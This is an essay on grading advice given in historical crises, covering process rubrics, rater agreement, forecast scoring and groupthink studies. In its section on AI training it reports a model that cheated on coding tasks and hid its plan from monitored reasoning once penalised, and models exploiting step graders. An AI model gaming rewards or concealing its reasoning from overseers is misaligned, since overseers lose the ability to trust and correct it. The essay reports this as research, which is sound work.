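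There are also standards for telling better counterfactuals from worse ones. Tetlock and Belkin proposed several in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and three of them are easy to apply to Cuba:

- **Change as little history as possible.** An air strike passes, because Kennedy was leaning towards one on the first day. A strike combined with a sudden change of leader in Moscow does not.
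- **Keep the assumptions consistent.** A grader who says that Khrushchev was too cautious to fight over Cuba needs a special reason to say that he would have seized Berlin in reply.
- **Look for implications that someone can check.** If Moscow would have used tactical weapons against a landing, Soviet leaders probably discussed doing so beforehand. The record of their meeting on 22 October shows that they did.

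A sceptic would reply that these standards can rule out bad counterfactuals but can't show which of the good ones is right. No archive records how Khrushchev would have responded to an attack that never happened, and he may not have known himself. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point about the Afghan Surge. To show that Obama was wrong to approve it, a critic would have to estimate its chance of success, its likely cost, the value of success and how the other options would have compared. They think nobody can estimate any of these objectively.

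A grader can't give untried advice an exact mark for its results. At best, the grader can give a range of marks and say which assumptions produce each end. If the advice looks good at one end and terrible at the other, the estimated outcome should not decide the mark.

Part of the advice can often still be tested, because an adviser who rejects the leader's course usually predicts what it will lead to. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose comparing such predictions with those of other people who had similar information, a measure they call relative foresight. Because everyone compared faced the same question, differences in difficulty between questions don't skew the comparison.

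They apply it to the 2011 raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden. Beforehand, officials put the chance that he was in the compound at between 40 and 95 per cent, and Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the average of 0.15 for the six estimates they use, including his own. They count this slightly against his foresight, although the raid was one of his most celebrated successes. By the same logic, his doubts about the Surge count in his favor even though he approved it.

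As with any Brier score, one case is weak evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend averaging over many decisions.

The measure suits a case-file test because every adviser can get the same file and the same questions. Suppose one adviser recommends bombing Cuba and gives the blockade a 20 per cent chance of getting the missiles out, while others who read the same file give it 50 per cent on average. Khrushchev's retreat is mild evidence against the first adviser's judgment of the blockade. It does not test what the adviser expected from the bombing, and a grader can assess that only by examining the adviser's reasons.

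## Rubrics that grade reasoning instead of results

Grading an adviser's reasons is easier if the grader has decided beforehand what good reasons should include. A process rubric is a written list of these criteria, with a scale for each. Decision analysts have used such lists for decades. In one common version, a good decision needs an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and a commitment to act. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann instead listed seven symptoms of poor decision-making, which the next section covers.

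For advice on a crisis, six criteria cover most of what matters:

- **Goals:** the adviser states what the leader should be trying to achieve, and which goal should give way if two of them conflict.
- **Options:** the adviser compares the recommended course with the serious alternatives, including unattractive ones.
- **Evidence:** the adviser uses the facts in the case file, considers how reliable they are, and keeps them apart from assumptions.
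- **Probabilities:** the adviser puts odds on the results that matter and explains them.
- **What would change the advice:** the adviser names the events or discoveries that should make the leader think again.
- **Fallback plans:** the adviser explains what to do if the recommended course fails.

### The American intelligence standard

Analysts in US intelligence agencies follow a similar list, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). It dates from 2007, after the intelligence failures over the 11 September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons. McMahon (2024) traces it to a law that required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to put someone in charge of analytic standards. McMahon also says the law incorporated the findings of the WMD Commission, but that can't be quite right, since Congress passed the law in 2004 and the commission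 reported in 2005.

The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for method. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainties, separate intelligence from assumptions, and assess alternative explanations. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are signs that would change a judgment if detected. Every agency must evaluate its own reports against the standards.

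Words for likelihood have fixed ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, and "likely" 55 to 80. This is much better than leaving readers to guess, but the ranges are too wide for scoring forecasts. If an analyst called the airlift "unlikely" to last the winter and it did last, the analyst's Brier score would be 0.30 if "unlikely" meant 45 per cent, but 0.64 if it meant 20 per cent.

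ICD 203's nine standards don't cover goals or fallback plans because intelligence analysts are not supposed to recommend policy. The directive forbids them to let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgments. A tester who uses the standards to grade advice therefore has to add criteria for goals and fallback plans.

One of the nine standards calls for accurate judgments, but only as accurate as the available information allows. Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, quote the 2007 version's caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and can only be evaluated afterwards. They regard the system as mainly one of process accountability, in which people answer for how they work rather than for their results.

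### An invented memo on Berlin

Suppose an adviser reads the Berlin file that stops on 21 July 1948 and writes this:

> I recommend sending more transport aircraft and continuing to negotiate, but not sending an armed convoy this month. We want to stay in Berlin and avoid a war, and if we cannot do both, avoiding war comes first. The city needs about 4,500 tons a day. I put the chance of supplying it by air through the winter at 35 per cent, because nobody has supplied so large a city this way and fog may close the airfields. General Clay is convinced that a convoy would get through, but he admits that it would be committed to going on once it crossed the border. I think a convoy would add ten percentage points to the chance of war. The Soviets will not shoot down our aircraft. If the city has less than three weeks' coal on 1 October, we should reconsider.

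The table gives its score on each criterion, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The last column shows how knowing that the airlift worked might tempt a grader to change the score.

| Criterion | Score | Reason | Effect of knowing the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 3 | States two aims and ranks them | Little or none |
| Options | 2 | Compares the airlift with a convoy but ignores withdrawal | Ignoring withdrawal looks sensible, because staying worked |
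| Evidence | 1 | Uses the tonnage and Clay's admission, but gives no grounds for the claim about Soviet restraint | The Soviets shot down no transports, so the claim looks like insight |
| Probabilities | 2 | Gives two figures but explains only one | 35 per cent looks too low |
| What would change the advice | 2 | Sets a coal level and a date, but no warning signs from the Soviets | The missing signs seem unimportant |
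| Fallback plans | 0 | "Think again" is not a plan | Nobody needed a plan, so its absence looks harmless |

The memo gets 10 out of 18. Everything in the "Reason" column comes from the memo and the July file, so a grader could have given these scores in 1948.

Suppose the grader gives in to some of the temptations, adding one point for options, two for evidence and one for fallback plans, and taking one off for probabilities. The total is now 13. If the Soviets had shot down a transport in August, the same grader might have given nothing for evidence and taken a point off for the missing warning signs, for a total of 8. These figures are invented, but they show how a grader can follow a process rubric and still grade by results.

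The evidence criterion is the most exposed to hindsight, because the grader has to decide which claims needed support. In July 1948, the claim that the Soviets would not shoot the planes down needed a lot of support, since the whole plan depended on it. A grader who knows that they never did can easily overlook that claim. The goals criterion is the least exposed because, as Baron and Hershey pointed out, an outcome is not evidence about values.

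Knowing the outcome can also bias the choice of criteria, before any grading begins. A tester who knows about the airlift might add the criterion "recognizes that air supply can be expanded". This gives marks for having the right answer, although it looks like a test of reasoning.

Adding up the scores also requires choosing how much each criterion counts. The total is 10 out of 18, or 56 per cent, if all six count equally. A tester who thinks a missing fallback plan is unforgivable in a crisis might count that criterion three times, which would lower the memo's score to 10 out of 24, or 42 per cent.

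### Measuring agreement between graders

If two careful graders give the memo 10 and 15, its score depends mostly on who graded it. Testers therefore need to measure inter-rater agreement.

The simplest is percentage agreement. Suppose two graders each judge 100 memos sound or unsound:

| | Grader B: sound | Grader B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: sound** | 70 | 10 |
| **Grader A: unsound** | 10 | 10 |

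The two graders agree on 80 memos out of 100, but they would often agree even without reading them, because each calls 80 per cent of the memos sound. If each said "sound" at random 80 per cent of the time, both would say it for 64 per cent of memos (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "unsound" for 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 per cent by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the formula, in which *P(a)* is the observed agreement and *P(e)* the agreement expected by chance:

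kappa = (*P(a)* − *P(e)*) / (1 − *P(e)*)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, meaning the graders achieved 38 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had called half the memos sound and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.60. Correcting for chance matters with historical advice because graders tend to approve of almost anything that led to a famous success, so percentage agreement will be high whether or not they have read carefully.

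Kappa in this form treats every disagreement as equally bad, which is unsuitable for marks out of 18. For numerical scores, researchers usually use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the memos:

ICC = variance between memos / (variance between memos + variance from graders)

Suppose the variance between memos is 4 and the variance from graders, including their lapses of attention, is 6. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for one grader is 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.40. Averaging three graders' marks cuts the variance from graders to 2, which raises the ICC to 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. A study can report either figure, so a reader should check which. The single-grader figure is the relevant one if only one person will mark each memo.

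The ICC also depends on how much the memos differ in quality. If they are about equally good, with a variance in quality of 1, the ICC for one grader falls to 1 / (1 + 6), or 0.14, even though the graders are just as careful. This problem is likely when a tester compares several strong AI systems, because their memos may be hard to tell apart.

### How far graders agree in practice

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested whether people can apply ICD 203 consistently. They used the rating scale ODNI's evaluators use, which describes what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent on each standard. The document that sets out the scale does not appear to be public, according to van Gelder (2019) in *The ODNI Rating Scale*.

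Over four days, fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. All the raters held or were studying for research degrees and had marked essays before. They first spent two hours practising on sample reports and resolving disagreements about what the criteria meant. The researchers dropped the standard about consistency with earlier analysis, which did not apply to these problems.

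The ICC for a single rater was only 0.366, which Marcoci and colleagues class as poor. If marks follow a bell curve, one can translate this into something more concrete. Take two reports at random and ask two raters which is better. They would give the same answer roughly 62 per cent of the time, when coin tosses would give 50. The last column of this table makes the same rough calculation for larger panels, assuming that two separate panels of that size average their marks:

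| Raters per panel | ICC | Chance that two panels rank two reports the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.608 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.768 | 78% |
| 15 | 0.897 | 85% |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. Three seems too few to decide which of two advisers is better on a single case, since two panels of three would rank the advisers differently nearly 30 per cent of the time. Three may be enough over many cases, because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out.

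Improving the rubric can help as much as adding raters. The raters disagreed badly about whether reports made effective use of visual information. Dropping that criterion raised the ICC for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the panel to six. A tester can find criteria like this with a small trial.

These results may be optimistic for historical advice, because the problem descriptions contained everything the reports needed, and real crises are messier. The raters were new to the scale, though, and Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether experienced evaluators might do better. Close agreement among graders also does not remove the hindsight bias they share.

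Medicine has more experience of grading past decisions from a file. Hospitals ask reviewers to judge care from a patient's notes, either as a whole or against a checklist. Posner, Caplan and Cheney had already shown that the severity of an injury sways reviewers when they published a study of overall judgments in 1996. Pairs of anaesthetists judged the care in 103 malpractice claims and agreed on 62 per cent of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.37.

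In *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010) compared rating care as a whole with rating it against a checklist. Staff in nine English hospitals reviewed 684 sets of notes. Agreement between reviewers from the same profession, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was between 0.46 and 0.52 for whole-care ratings and between 0.61 and 0.88 for checklists.

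Doctors, nurses and non-clinical audit staff agreed poorly in their overall ratings of the same notes, with an ICC between the groups of only 0.24 to 0.43. Their written comments may explain this, as doctors concentrated on technical aspects of care, nurses on how staff had delivered it, and audit staff mostly reported facts. A panel of diplomats, historians and computer scientists could easily disagree in the same way about a memo on Berlin.

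The checklist produced higher agreement but showed less difference between hospitals. In the second part of the study, nearly all of the 20 hospitals scored well on it, while overall ratings varied more. When everybody meets a criterion, percentage agreement is high, but the criterion doesn't help a grader distinguish good work from bad. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend using both methods, which is sensible for advice too. A grader could answer specific questions about a memo first and then rate it as a whole.

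Agreement between graders also depends on what they are asked to judge. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that Dutch reviewers agreed on whether a patient had suffered harm from care, but not on whether the harm was preventable, which depends on what would have happened with different care. Graders should likewise agree much more on whether a memo gives a fallback plan than on whether the plan would have worked, though the second question matters more.

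### Well-presented advice that is wrong

A more serious objection is that an adviser can meet every criterion while badly misunderstanding the situation. An adviser in July 1948 might be convinced that Moscow has already decided on war, and still write a memo that ranks goals, compares four options, gives careful odds, lists warning signs and ends with an evacuation plan. That memo might get 16 out of 18. The evidence criterion will reveal the mistake only if the file contains strong evidence against it, and the file has little direct evidence of what Stalin wanted.

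The raters in the ICD 203 study ran into milder versions of this. One complained that a report could score highly for presenting a clear message even if it didn't answer the question. Others said that the scale rewarded headings, or gave marks for supplying evidence even when the evidence was weak. An analyst who stated a probability without explaining it got "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake could lose marks. Advisers who know they will be graded this way have a reason to explain less.

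An organization can test whether good process scores go with accurate judgment. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that intelligence agencies have made a "massive institutional bet" that they do. Supervisors rate analysts on how well they follow the guidelines, so the agencies could compare those ratings with how often the analysts are right. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the ratings may be biased, since supervisors may see better reasoning in analysts who agree with them. They also found no evidence that the special techniques taught to analysts for avoiding bias worked.

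The hospital study looked for a similar link but found no clear one. Hospitals with lower death rates tended to have higher scores for quality of care, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against process grading, because with 20 hospitals a simple correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and a whole hospital's death rate is a crude measure of how well it treats two conditions. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that process measures may be more useful for patients with these conditions. They may be right, but one would expect the same result if the scores had missed something important about the care.

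The best evidence linking the quality of people's reasoning to their accuracy comes from a large forecasting tournament, described below. Trained raters scored the written reasons that people gave for their forecasts, without seeing the forecasts. People whose reasons got higher marks also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Longer explanations also got higher marks, which is a concern when grading AI systems because they can easily write at any length.

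The natural remedy is to score forecasts as well as reasoning. Alongside the memo, each adviser could give probabilities for the same set of questions, such as whether the Soviets will shoot down an Allied transport before the end of 1948 or offer terms by October. The adviser who thinks Moscow wants war will probably put high odds on a shootdown, and will get a poor Brier score because it never happened. Forecasts test an adviser's beliefs about the world, which the rubric mostly cannot do. Graders still need the rubric to catch the missing fallback plan, which no forecast would reveal.

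Scored forecasts would also catch excessive caution. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that intelligence training constantly warns against overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence, although recent studies have found underconfidence in analysts' forecasts. A rubric that rewards expressing uncertainty could make underconfidence worse. An adviser who gives every forecast a probability of 55 per cent will look modest, and only comparing the forecasts with events can show that many of the probabilities should have been 85 per cent.

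In their chapter on accountability, Tetlock and Mellers list the usual objections to scoring forecasts. Analysts can raise their scores by choosing easy questions, or claim that they were wrong only about the timing. A warning may lead a government to prevent what it predicted, which makes a good forecast look bad. And nobody can score a forecast about a policy that the government did not adopt. A case-file test avoids the first two problems because the tester can set the same questions and deadlines for every adviser. It largely avoids the third because the adviser's memo arrives decades too late to affect events, but it still can't score forecasts about policies that were not adopted.

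It is better to report the two scores separately than to add them. Forecast scores need many cases before luck averages out, while a rubric can show a fault in a single memo. An adviser with good rubric scores and poor forecasts over fifty crises probably writes well but doesn't understand the events it writes about. One with the opposite record may have good intuitions that it can't explain or, if it is an AI system, may remember what happened.

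### What each kind of grading does to the people graded

People change how they work when they know how they will be judged. Tetlock and Mellers describe American intelligence agencies as caught in "accountability ping-pong". After a missed attack, critics demand more warnings, so analysts issue them on weaker evidence. False alarms follow, critics complain, and analysts go back to requiring stronger evidence. These shifts change which mistakes analysts make but don't make them better at telling real threats from imaginary ones.

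Analysts can also defend themselves by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical assessment of North Korea, in which the regime will "quite likely" continue as before, though a change of leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" in either direction. No outcome could prove it wrong. Tetlock and Mellers think analysts have good reason to write like this when critics judge them by unpredictable results, and they want agencies to use numerical probabilities and keep score over many forecasts.

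*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compare holding people accountable for their process with holding them accountable for their results. The early findings mostly favored process. In one experiment, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants judged other people's attitudes and expected to answer for either their method or their accuracy. Those answering for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning their stated odds matched the facts more closely. One explanation is that demanding accuracy makes people anxious without telling them how to achieve it.

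Later experiments make the advantage look less general. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability consistently improved judgment in fairly simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to more complex ones, where people have to take in a pattern as a whole. Crisis advice is surely closer to the complex kind. Another paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports the null result stated in its title.

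Patil and colleagues also point out that laboratory participants who had to justify their methods usually did not know what the experimenter considered a good method. People in that position tend to think broadly and even-handedly, because they can't tell which objections they will face. Employees normally do know what their managers want, and may just supply it. This suggests that a tester might learn more by asking an adviser for its reasons without showing it the rubric, though some good advisers will then leave out a fallback plan because nobody asked for one.

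The largest test took place in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. All received the same 90-minute training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on process, on accuracy, or on both equally.

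Half of each process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to relevant news. The other half came from raters' marks for written reasons. The process group still did worst. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier scores were 0.28 for the accuracy group, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. The gap was larger on questions later in the season, which suggests that people judged on accuracy learned more from their mistakes.

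For individual forecasters the difference was smaller and only just significant. Some of it may come from faster feedback, since the accuracy group got feedback whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while the process group got its scores monthly. A sample letter to the process group also opens with a statement that they will be judged on accuracy, and the explanation of the process scores comes later. If the researchers sent it in that form, it would have made the two groups less distinct, and the true effect could be larger.

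The one benefit of process grading was that it made explanations more persuasive. Raters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6 per cent of the process group's explanations, against 8.2 per cent of the accuracy group's. These changes improved the raters' forecasts by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation.

Someone judged on accuracy in that tournament could learn from more than 130 questions in ten months. Few leaders or their advisers get nearly that much feedback, and in a crisis most of it comes too late. The results are a good argument for including scored forecasts in a test with many cases, but they give little support to judging anyone by the outcome of one crisis.

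### Training AI on its steps or its answers

AI developers face a similar choice when they train models. They can reward a model for a correct final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or for each sound step on the way to an answer, which is called process supervision.

Early results on mathematics made process supervision, which grades each step of the reasoning, look promising. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that models trained this way gave about as many wrong final answers to school problems as models trained only on answers, but that the answer-trained models more often reached the right one through faulty reasoning. A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, compared a model trained to check individual steps with one trained to check final answers. Each model chose the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems.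 The step-checker's choices were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the answer-checker's.

By 2025 outcome rewards had produced striking progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and the model learned to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but reported that it was hard to define a step, hard to judge whether one was correct, and easy for the model to exploit whatever did the judging.

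This does not show that outcome rewards would work for crisis advice. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and the model can attempt thousands of such problems. Neither is true of a crisis like Berlin. For questions without a checkable answer, developers have begun to use rubrics as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues did this for medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and got better results than with a single overall rating.

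An adviser trained on a rubric, rather than only tested with one, could learn to write a memo that scores well on "evidence" and "options" but justifies a conclusion it reached in some other way. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar problem in a model that cheated on coding tasks and often described its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. After heavy training that penalized such thoughts, the model left them out of its reasoning but kept cheating. A tester should therefore keep the grading rubric and the test cases out of the adviser's training.

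## Whether sound procedure goes with good results in international crises

A memo that scores 16 out of 18 on a process rubric is more useful to a leader than one that scores 8 only if the reasoning the rubric rewards tends to lead to better results. For example, if sound advice succeeded 70 per cent of the time and unsound advice 50 per cent, a leader who followed sound advice through ten crises could expect seven successes instead of five.

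Comparing several options takes time, and a leader who keeps re-examining a choice may act too late. Whether such habits improve results is therefore a question of fact, even if a decision analyst might say that good reasoning is better by definition. A few psychologists and political scientists have tried to answer it quantitatively.

### Seven symptoms

Most of them used a list that Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. Janis had studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He blamed them on "groupthink", in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. In his theory, groupthink produces seven defects in the group's decision-making, which make failure more likely. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), a critical review of the theory, reproduces the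 list. The table applies it to the invented Berlin memo.

| Symptom of defective decision-making | In the Berlin memo |
|---|---|
| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Present: ignores withdrawal |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | Absent: states two aims and ranks them |
| Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | Absent: gives the airlift only a 35 per cent chance and explains why |
| Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | Absent: gives Clay's case for the convoy before rejecting it |
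| Poor information search | Not applicable: the adviser has only the file |
| Selective bias in processing information | Arguably present: accepts a convenient claim about Soviet restraint without evidence |
| Failure to develop contingency plans | Present |

The symptoms overlap heavily with the rubric's criteria for goals, options, evidence and fallback plans, so research on the symptoms is also evidence about those criteria. None of the seven symptoms is about probabilities. The list also covers only mistakes, and Aldag and Fuller object to this by comparison with football, where a team needs to do more than avoid fumbles and interceptions.

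### Nineteen crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War, looking for the seven symptoms of poor decision-making in each case. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises in which the president's decision-making showed more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

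This was an improvement on Janis's earlier work, which compared five fiascoes with two successes he had chosen himself. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), reports that the 19 crises ran from 1947 to 1973 and that the researchers scored symptoms and outcomes independently.

Nineteen cases is still a small sample, so a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, only about one such study in four would produce a significant result, and every study that did would overstate the correlation by at least half. A measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true one from 0.20 to 0.83. A sample this size can provide some evidence that bad procedure and bad results go together, but not a precise estimate of how closely.

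### The best-documented case

Janis regarded the Cuban missile crisis as a model of careful decision-making. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used the crisis to attack the whole study by Herek and colleagues. He argued that new evidence made their sources look incomplete, and that this put both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process in doubt.

The evidence was changing quickly at the time. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, introduced transcripts of meetings of Kennedy's advisory group, the ExComm, and wrote that historians were only then getting access to some important documents. Earlier accounts often came from people with reputations to protect. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes early writings that portrayed a heroic president and his brother making the Soviets back down, followed by memoirs from Rusk,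 McNamara and others that flattered Kennedy less but still claimed victory. A coder who relies on books like these will probably find too few symptoms.

The score also depends on when the coder thinks the decision began. Esser describes a reanalysis by McCauley (1989), who split the crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group first agreed quickly that the crisis needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. It then carefully considered what form the response should take, which is the part Janis admired. Both decisions led to the same peaceful ending, so the crisis can be counted as evidence for or against the theory.

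Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). Whichever side was right, one crisis out of 19 is unlikely to overturn the result. Suppose the original correlation was 0.60, the crises averaged 2.5 symptoms with a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome of the missile crisis was one standard deviation better than average. Changing its score from no symptoms to four would lower the correlation to about 0.51.

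The other 18 crises are a bigger worry, because if coders misjudged the best-documented one, they probably made mistakes about crises with thinner records too. Random mistakes would usually make a real link between procedure and results look weaker than it is. But if coders tended to miss symptoms in crises that ended well, their mistakes could make a link appear where none exists.

### Later crises

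*Antecedents of groupthink*, a 1996 article, examined whether conditions such as a lack of impartial leadership cause the symptoms. It drew on the same 19 crises, so it is not an independent test of whether the symptoms go with bad results.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, did use new cases, taking 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, all later than the crises in the 1987 study. They defined each feature of the process, then scored every case after reading case studies extensively. For the outcomes, they surveyed 21 foreign-policy experts about each decision's effect on national interests and international conflict.

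Schafer and Crichlow divided the possible influences into the situation (such as stress and time pressure), the structure of the group, and how the group handled information. Group structure and information handling were significantly related to both outcomes, while the situation mattered very little. Finding the same general pattern in a new set of cases is the best evidence that the link in the first 19 was not just chance. But a regression with several variables and only 31 cases can easily fit some of the data by chance, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the size of any one effect.

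Their book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), covers 39 cases from nine administrations, including a detailed study of the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. They again conclude that the process significantly affects results. They also argue that staffing and the structure of central decision-making bodies set an administration's path before any issue comes up. With 39 cases, a simple correlation still has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant.

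The experts' outcome ratings are judgments too. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider expert consensus a useful guide to leaders' competence, but warn that widely shared opinions do not always reflect rigorous analysis. An expert who remembers a decision as badly made may also rate its results harshly, which would strengthen the apparent link between process and outcome.

### How a known result could create the link

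Scoring symptoms and outcomes separately stops a coder from adjusting one score to match the other, but the coder still knows the outcome, because anyone who reads several histories of a crisis will learn how it ended. Herek and colleagues and Schafer and Crichlow all faced this problem because they scored real events from the historical record.

Aldag and Fuller raised a similar objection to groupthink research in general. They cite *Implicit theories and the evaluation of group process and performance* (Guzzo, Wagner and colleagues, 1986) as evidence that people who hear of a bad outcome infer a bad process. People may do this because they have their own theories about how successful groups behave and use them to fill in what they did not see.

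In earlier experiments of this kind, the experimenter always told participants how well the group did, so they may simply have taken this as a hint about how to rate it. Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect in Ratings*, let participants watch a work group and form their own impression of its performance. They concluded that the effect was genuine and probably came from a systematic bias in how people respond.

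The outcome can also influence the histories themselves. Jervis observed that intelligence successes rarely get as much scrutiny as failures. If historians also search disasters more closely for ignored warnings, even a fair coder will count more of them in those cases.

In a 1992 study that Esser considers the most rigorous of the historical ones, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately coded ten cases as the historians who wrote the source books and articles saw them. They then compared each case with ideal patterns of good and bad group behavior. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his original cases. We would expect this match if Janis was right, but also if knowing how the cases turned out had influenced both him and the historians.

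A rough calculation shows how much of a correlation this could produce. Suppose that procedure has no effect on results and that half of all crises end well. Let *d* be the gap between the average process scores of crises that ended well and those that ended badly, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the whole gap comes from knowing the outcome, then:

correlation between process score and outcome = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

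The correlation is 0.19 if *d* is 0.39, the average Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias. It is 0.48 if *d* is 1.10, the outcome effect Aiyer and colleagues found when a physician chose surgery. With 19 cases, a correlation of 0.48 would be just large enough to be significant, even if procedure made no difference to the results.

The real distortion is probably smaller than in the surgery experiment, because a coder checking for seven defined symptoms has less freedom than someone giving an overall rating. But everyone in the surgery experiment received the same facts, while historians may select different facts when they write about successes than when they write about failures.

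Some evidence also suggests that the outcome does not completely determine the coding. The 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran failed, and eight servicemen died. Yet Tetlock and colleagues found that the decision did not fit the groupthink pattern, and Esser lists it among the carefully made ones. An earlier, more casual study by Smith (1984) found all eight signs of groupthink in the same decision, which suggests that looser methods leave more room for the outcome to influence the findings.

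### Easier crises and better leaders

Even if every process score were accurate, good procedure might not be what caused the good results. Some crises may simply be easier, so that governments both handle them more carefully and have a better chance of success. In this invented example, procedure makes no difference to the chance of success:

| Type of crisis | Successes with good procedure | Successes with poor procedure |
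|---|---|---|
| Easy (80% succeed) | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Hard (30% succeed) | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| All | 73 of 110 (66%) | 37 of 90 (41%) |

Good procedure seems to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, but only because it is more common in easy crises.

The psychology of stress makes this plausible. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) explains that moderate stress can improve performance, but that severe or prolonged stress impairs attention and makes thinking more rigid. People can often recover if they have time, which a sudden crisis may not allow. A dangerous crisis with a short deadline could therefore produce more symptoms and be more likely to end badly.

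Schafer and Crichlow's results count against this explanation, because stress and time pressure did little to predict either the outcome or how well the group handled information. But other things also make a crisis hard. A government in a weak military position, for example, may have fewer options to survey and be more likely to lose.

The leader could also be a common cause of sound procedure and good results. In their book, Schafer and Crichlow link leaders' psychological characteristics to the quality of the process. A patient leader might run good meetings and also negotiate well, in which case some of the effect of the negotiating would be attributed to the meetings.

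### Experiments and ordinary organizations

Experiments can avoid these problems by giving some groups a procedure and others none, then scoring their decisions by a fixed standard. Esser describes one by Callaway, Marriott and Esser (1985), in which student groups ranked items by how useful they would be to survivors of a fire at sea, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of experts. Groups that followed set procedures took longer but did no better.

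A similar experiment by Callaway and Esser (1984) also found no effect at first. When they reclassified the teams by how cohesive the members said they felt, highly cohesive teams without procedures had made worse decisions. Because this pattern appeared only after the reclassification, it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, conclude that few experiments have found worse decisions under groupthink conditions. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. They cite Flowers (1977) as one of the experiments showing no harm to performance, but according to Esser, Flowers did not measure the quality of decisions. Experimental tasks such as ranking survival gear are also very different from dealing with a rival government, where there is no expert answer and the situation changes while people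 talk.

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 real teams facing impending crises. Symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed, and one cluster of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. But if the true correlation between defective decision-making and poor performance were 0.30, a study with 30 teams would fail to detect it nearly two times out of three.

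A modest benefit from good procedure is still more plausible than none, because two separate sets of foreign-policy cases support it and it is easy to see how a neglected option or a missing fallback plan could do harm. The benefit is probably smaller than the historical studies suggest, since knowledge of the outcome and differences between crises could both inflate their estimates.

### From a government's procedure to an adviser's memo

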